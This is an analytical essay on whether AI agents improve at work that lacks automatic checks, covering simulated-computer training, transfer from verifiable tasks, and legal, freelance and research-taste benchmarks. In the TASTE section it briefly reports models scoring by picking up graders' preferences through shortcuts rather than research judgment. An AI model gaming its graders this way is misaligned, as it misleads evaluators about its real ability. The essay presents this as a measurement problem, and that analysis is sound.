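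More seriously, the record contains only what happened. It may show that a candidate bought television advertisements and won, but not whether she would have won without them. A model could learn to predict elections very well from polls without learning how to run a campaign. To choose between actions, an agent has to predict what would follow from each one, including those nobody took. Better forecasts would help most where people have tried many different actions in similar circumstances, which is more common in running shops than in Senate races.

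### Worlds that an AI builds

Patel expected computer use to advance quickly once AI could build accurate copies of websites and programs on its own. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and three universities, tests a version of this idea. According to 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers had a coding agent build personal computers for 36 fictional people, each with a job, contacts, favorite websites and plans. The agent added files and database records to each computer one day at a time. The researchers kept a day's work only if two replays produced the same state. By the last day, the average computer held about 170,000 records.

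In one task, Jordan is about to run a half marathon and wants to choose a watch. The agent has to use a short program to rank the watches in Jordan's training notes, find the right watch on an imitation of Amazon from a description of how the watch looks, add it to the cart, record the choice in a log and tell a friend. The task doesn't use the real Amazon, so any number of agents can repeat it.

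Good tasks were also hard to produce. The researchers had agents attempt each draft at least six times. Three judges then assessed every attempt: a short checking program, a language model, and an agent that could inspect the computer. A draft survived only if the three judges agreed on every attempt, at least one attempt succeeded, and the agents didn't always succeed without hints. The researchers also told the inspecting agent that the opposite verdict was correct, and sent the task back for revision if the agent changed its verdict. Only 341 of 2,551 drafts passed.

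Some of the 87% of tasks that failed were too easy or impossible, so not all of them had bad verifiers. Still, the researchers had to discard most of their tasks even though they could reset their computers at will. This suggests that replayable environments don't end the shortage of verifiers and may make it more obvious. According to 机器之心, two Qwen models trained only on these invented computers improved on all eight outside benchmarks, so the practice carried over to other computer tasks. The project supplied both repetition and verifiers, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

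Patel proposes a more ambitious method, which he calls dreaming. After working for a user, a model would use a large amount of computing power to build a simulation of that user's work. It would practice different strategies in the simulation and update its weights based on what succeeded. A week of real experience might then support thousands of weeks of simulated practice.

His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a human novice who had practiced for the same time. It plays through dozens of imagined steps for every step in the real game, so it needs little real experience, although it needs a great deal of practice in total. If agents could practice this way at work, they could partly make up for learning so little from each example.

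Patel himself calls the idea speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a game. Atari is also unusually easy to learn from. The rules never change, the score is on the screen, and two hours of play include tens of thousands of moves that show how the game responds. A new business offers nothing comparable. Software is somewhere in between because its behavior follows from code that another program can imitate. That may be why simulated computers are already used for training, while simulated markets are still only an idea.

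Dreaming would let the agent repeat a task without limit, but the results would be only as accurate as the model's representation of the world. Suppose the simulation swaps the success rates of the two shop strategies, so that the one that really succeeds 50% of the time appears to succeed 60% of the time. The agent could run all 768 trials in an afternoon and would probably conclude, with high statistical confidence, that the worse strategy was better. To discover the mistake, it would have to compare its simulation with real shops, whose results would still take six months.

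## Whether skill from verifiable tasks carries over to the rest

Practice on simulated computers may teach an agent skills that are useful elsewhere, or it may only make the agent better at using simulated computers. Transfer is when training on some tasks improves an agent's performance on tasks it was not trained on. If practice at mathematics and programming also makes an agent better at legal work, developers need a verifier for legal work less, and the agent has less to learn from lawyers' corrections.

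Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model only on checkable tasks and testing it on others, but these experiments mostly use small models. Test scores are available for far more capable released models, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a gain came from transfer, as with OpenAI's Deep Research.

### Training on checkable tasks alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics showed no matching gain in the other areas.

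The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on math problems, using different methods. With reinforcement learning, its gains carried over well to other subjects, but models that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities. This fits Patel's point that reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as the outcome requires, whereas imitation also changes its style and habits.

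*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares open models before and after RLVR, and also tests models trained on a single subject across several subjects. The models improved a lot on tasks similar to those they had trained on, but their gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear when the tasks required a different pattern of reasoning.

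In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for the mixed results. They assembled 92,000 checkable examples from six fields. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other fields, but they needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables. Pretraining data contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three fields. Reinforcement learning on one subject may therefore bring out a model's existing skill in another subject without creating new skill there.

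If that is right, training on mathematics should help most with work that people have written about at length, such as law. It would do little for the case that worries Patel, because almost nothing has been written about the habits of one accounting office.

Transfer also occurs before reinforcement learning begins. Toner notes that adding code to a model's pretraining improved its answers to logical problems that involved no code. She adds that researchers have no good theory of why such spillover happens and can't predict how much a given model will show.

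The Qwen agents trained on invented computers also got better at other computer tasks. But GRPO barely changed the general knowledge and reasoning of Guo and colleagues' small model.

Almost all these tests have answers that a program can check, so they show transfer from one checkable task to another. A more relevant experiment would start with two copies of a strong model and give only one much more training in mathematics and code. Experts would then compare the two models' business plans or research memos without knowing which model wrote which. A few hundred comparisons would cost little compared with the training.

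### Legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a set of legal tasks in May 2026. In each task, the agent gets an instruction and a client's documents, and must produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Todd cites these results as evidence of fast progress in a field that relies on expert judgment.

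The November figure comes from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.25%, and the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.08%. Vals AI warns that these results are not comparable with those from the older version of the benchmark. For the new version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met and replaced a mismatched document. Vals AI also stopped runs from failing when an agent filled its context window. Some of the rise from zero therefore comes from these changes to the test.

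Scores on the new version are comparable because Vals AI reran every model. GPT-6 Astra completed 7.08% of the tasks, less than half as many as its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So at least that family of models improved.

The scoring rule can make progress look more sudden than it is, because an agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27% of the tasks. Suppose each task had 35 criteria and an agent's chance of meeting each one were independent of the others. Raising the share of criteria met from 90% to 96.3% would then raise the share of tasks completed from about 2.5% (0.9³⁵) to about 27% (0.963³⁵). A client may still care more about completed tasks, since one wrong clause can ruin a contract.

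It is unclear how much of this progress comes from transfer from verifiable tasks. Harvey published part of the benchmark so that developers could improve their agents with it, and developers can use a list of criteria to reward a model in training as easily as to test it. The ranking of models also fits poorly with the idea that general skill decides the result. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship, completed 5% of the tasks, while Muse Ember completed 25% at about 12 cents per task. Practice on legal documents, or familiarity with the file tools the benchmark supplies, may matter more than strength in mathematics.

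Two AI models grade the work, so the scores have the usual weaknesses of model judges. An agent could meet every criterion and still give advice that an experienced lawyer would reject.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of paid freelance work, and people grade the results. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The headline score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

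Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5% (about 6 projects) in October 2025 to 16.1% (about 39 projects) in July 2026. Scale AI, which helped make the benchmark, had used the 2.5% figure in its conference abstract to support the claim that progress is limited where verification is weak. Because the best score has since risen more than sixfold, the 2.5% figure no longer supports that claim well.

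This is the best evidence that agents are improving at work that has no automatic check, since people judged the results against a professional standard. But it doesn't separate transfer from other causes of improvement. Much of the work ends in a file that code can produce, such as a 3D model or a web app, so better programming would raise the score directly. Developers may also have trained agents on similar projects with rubrics.

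The projects are also easier to assess than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. For example, a freelancer can design a logo from a clear brief, but a design director also has to decide whether the company needs a new one.

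### Judging arguments

Philosophy seems even harder to grade, because experts often disagree about the answer. LMCA, the Redwood Research benchmark that Todd cites, avoids this problem by grading individual arguments. A reader can agree with a conclusion and still see that an argument for it is bad.

According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 560 position statements and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts in the relevant field supplied 2,140 ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', so a model that rates everything too generously can still score well if it ranks the arguments roughly correctly.

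The scores have improved steadily for three years. Todd calculates that if the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. However, each argument has only about one and a half ratings on average, so a model's score also depends on how much individual experts happen to agree. No model can match the ratings of two good philosophers who disagree about the same argument.

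Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark and two related ones because much of the thinking needed to manage AI risks can't practically be tested against results. The trend is therefore directly relevant to whether agents can improve without such feedback. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate this kind of reasoning. That suggests released models have more of the ability than they show by default, as we would expect if it had transferred from other training. It also means a developer could raise the score with a modest set of expert ratings, much as Toner predicted, and outsiders could easily mistake the result for pure transfer.

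### Two tests of research judgment

Research judgment, often called taste, includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It matters a great deal to the argument that AI will soon invent better ways of learning. Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how good models are at it:

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Design experiments on a set problem | Choose the better of two research proposals |
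| Measure of success | Performance for the computing used | Agreement with an experienced researcher |
| Feedback during the test | The result of each experiment | None |
| Size | 8 problems | 92 pairs |
| Best model | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | 60%, against an estimated 77% for people |

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on. To keep programming skill from affecting the result, the tested model only plans experiments and draws conclusions, and the same coding agent carries out the plans for every model. Work stops after 40 hours of computing on an advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best attempt on each problem serves as the human baseline.

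The multiplier measures taste by how efficiently a model uses computing. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of two. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

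But when Sherburn measured final performance instead, the acceleration disappeared, and the score kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because later experiments usually bring smaller gains. Suppose an expert's score rises by five points each time the computing doubles, reaching 75 points after 40 hours. A model that is always five points ahead will reach 75 after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of two, but its final score is only 80. Todd's emphasis on the acceleration is fair if computing time is what holds researchers back. The slower trend is more informative for someone who wants to know how much better the final results are.

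*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could tell which AI safety research was worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

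Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leading models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It does show a large gap between the models and the researchers.

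### What lowers the scores on TASTE

Some of the gap comes from how models interpret the task. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often judged by that standard anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, whereas random guessing would get about half. When Baig and colleagues removed the original question, models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. So part of the low score comes from a habit that developers could probably train away. Models may have acquired it because training rewards them for answering the question.

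Some models improved when shown examples of researchers' preferences, and others did not. The models' explanations suggest that they often used shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that scores better this way has learned the graders' preferences without learning about research.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection is reasonable because a good researcher would check what others had already tried. More time might raise both scores, but it isn't clear which would rise more.

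Even a perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model agreed with these ten people, who might like a proposal that would fail or dislike one that would lead to an important discovery. TasteVal avoids this weakness by measuring what the experiments achieved, which is possible because someone else has already chosen the problem and decided how to score it. It therefore tests judgment within a verifiable task, while TASTE tests judgment about which task to take on.

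An agent can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other if it is excellent at finding experiments that raise a given score but poor at judging whether the score is worth raising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project that fits this pattern, in which Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weaker supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

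### Choosing a question

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-designed research with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a similar split. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This matters because good study design usually follows rules that a textbook can state, while what makes a question important is much harder to write down or check.

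*IdeaTaste* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, complicates this pattern. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and had them propose new work in four fields. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

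This result does not necessarily contradict the political science one, because the two tests define a good direction differently. A model can match the broad direction of a field by following what is popular, while Hall and Myers wanted questions better than an expert's. *IdeaTaste* also penalizes an original idea that nobody pursued in 2026, even if it was better than the ideas researchers did pursue. Researchers cannot yet use any of these tests to tell whether a model's unusual suggestion is foolish or ahead of its time.

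### Anthropic's curve and Ord's objection

Anthropic argues that hard-to-measure skills are improving along with the rest. According to *When AI builds itself*, every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and open-ended work, has "so far followed the same curve". Anthropic has not yet seen that curve bend and considers a stall unlikely.

Toby Ord, who had estimated how little information RLVR gets from long attempts, disputed this in June 2026. He argued that skill transfers less well to work that is hard to check, so progress there may plateau at a lower level. If so, more training on mathematics and code would keep raising scores in those fields long after it had stopped helping much with strategy or taste.

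Anthropic's strongest figure is that Claude Code, its coding agent, succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks its engineers gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counted a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. The problem was open-ended because nobody knew where to look, but the solution was easy to check because the crashes would stop if it worked. Progress on such tasks is weak evidence of progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

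Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research judgment. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and a Claude model that knew how the session had ended decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026.

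The improvement is encouraging, but the company deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgment than a researcher. The judge may also favor plans like those a related model would write. And each choice was about the next step in an investigation that someone had already decided was worthwhile.

Anthropic accepts much of the premise of Ord's objection. It reports large gaps when Claude has to choose goals, and says that more computing power and data might not be able to produce the judgment of a great researcher. Anthropic and Ord disagree about what to expect next. Anthropic compares research taste to explaining jokes and understanding other people's beliefs, which models failed at for a time and then learned. Those examples suggest that skill from verifiable tasks carries over, since few developers would have built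 a verifier for jokes. But models may have learned these skills from the enormous amount people have written about jokes and other people's beliefs, and people have written very little about why they abandoned a promising experiment.

### Telling a lag from a plateau

Todd expects hard-to-check work to follow a couple of years behind. Ord's objection implies that it may stop short. Early in the process, both predictions fit the same scores. Suppose a success rate follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. One kind of work will eventually reach 100%, and the other will never get past 50%:

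| Year | Heading for 100% | Heading for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% |

For the first two years, no practical benchmark could distinguish the two. The best scores on freelance projects and Harvey's legal tasks, 16% and 27%, are still in the range where the two differ by only a few points. Rapid growth from a low starting point is good evidence that agents are still improving at such work, but poor evidence of how good they will eventually get.

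Testing each new model on the same human-graded projects would help once the scores had passed the middle of the range. The graders would also have to recognize work better than the professional's. Otherwise, the scores would stop rising at the professional's level even if the models kept improving.

Developers could also record when models reach the level of a novice, an ordinary professional and a leading expert in each field. Suppose models reach these levels in programming in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If law stays two years behind, they will reach them there in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If going from professional to expert takes much longer in law, or never happens, transfer is probably weakening. Dates are easier to compare across fields than test scores, because ten points on a legal test and ten points on a programming test aren't the same amount of skill.

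A laboratory could test Ord's objection more directly by training several copies of a model with increasing amounts of mathematics and code, keeping all other training the same. If scores on hard-to-check work stopped rising while mathematics kept improving, that would be strong evidence that the gains from transfer level off. The laboratory could then add a legal rubric to one copy's training and lawyers' corrections to another's. Comparing how much each improved would show whether law had lacked a verifier or a better way to use feedback. Companies already have the models and computing power to run these experiments, but they seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to do so.

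### Work that no benchmark covers

Like the benchmarks Jason Wei cites, these tests of hard-to-check work include only tasks that someone has found a way to grade, so average scores probably overstate how well agents do such work.

TASTE shows how this happens. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs about which a researcher felt strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. This was reasonable, because without agreement they had nothing to score a model against. But research groups also have to choose between proposals that divide their best people, and those choices may affect their results more than the easy ones. A model's score would be the same whether it became very good at these harder choices or made no progress on them.
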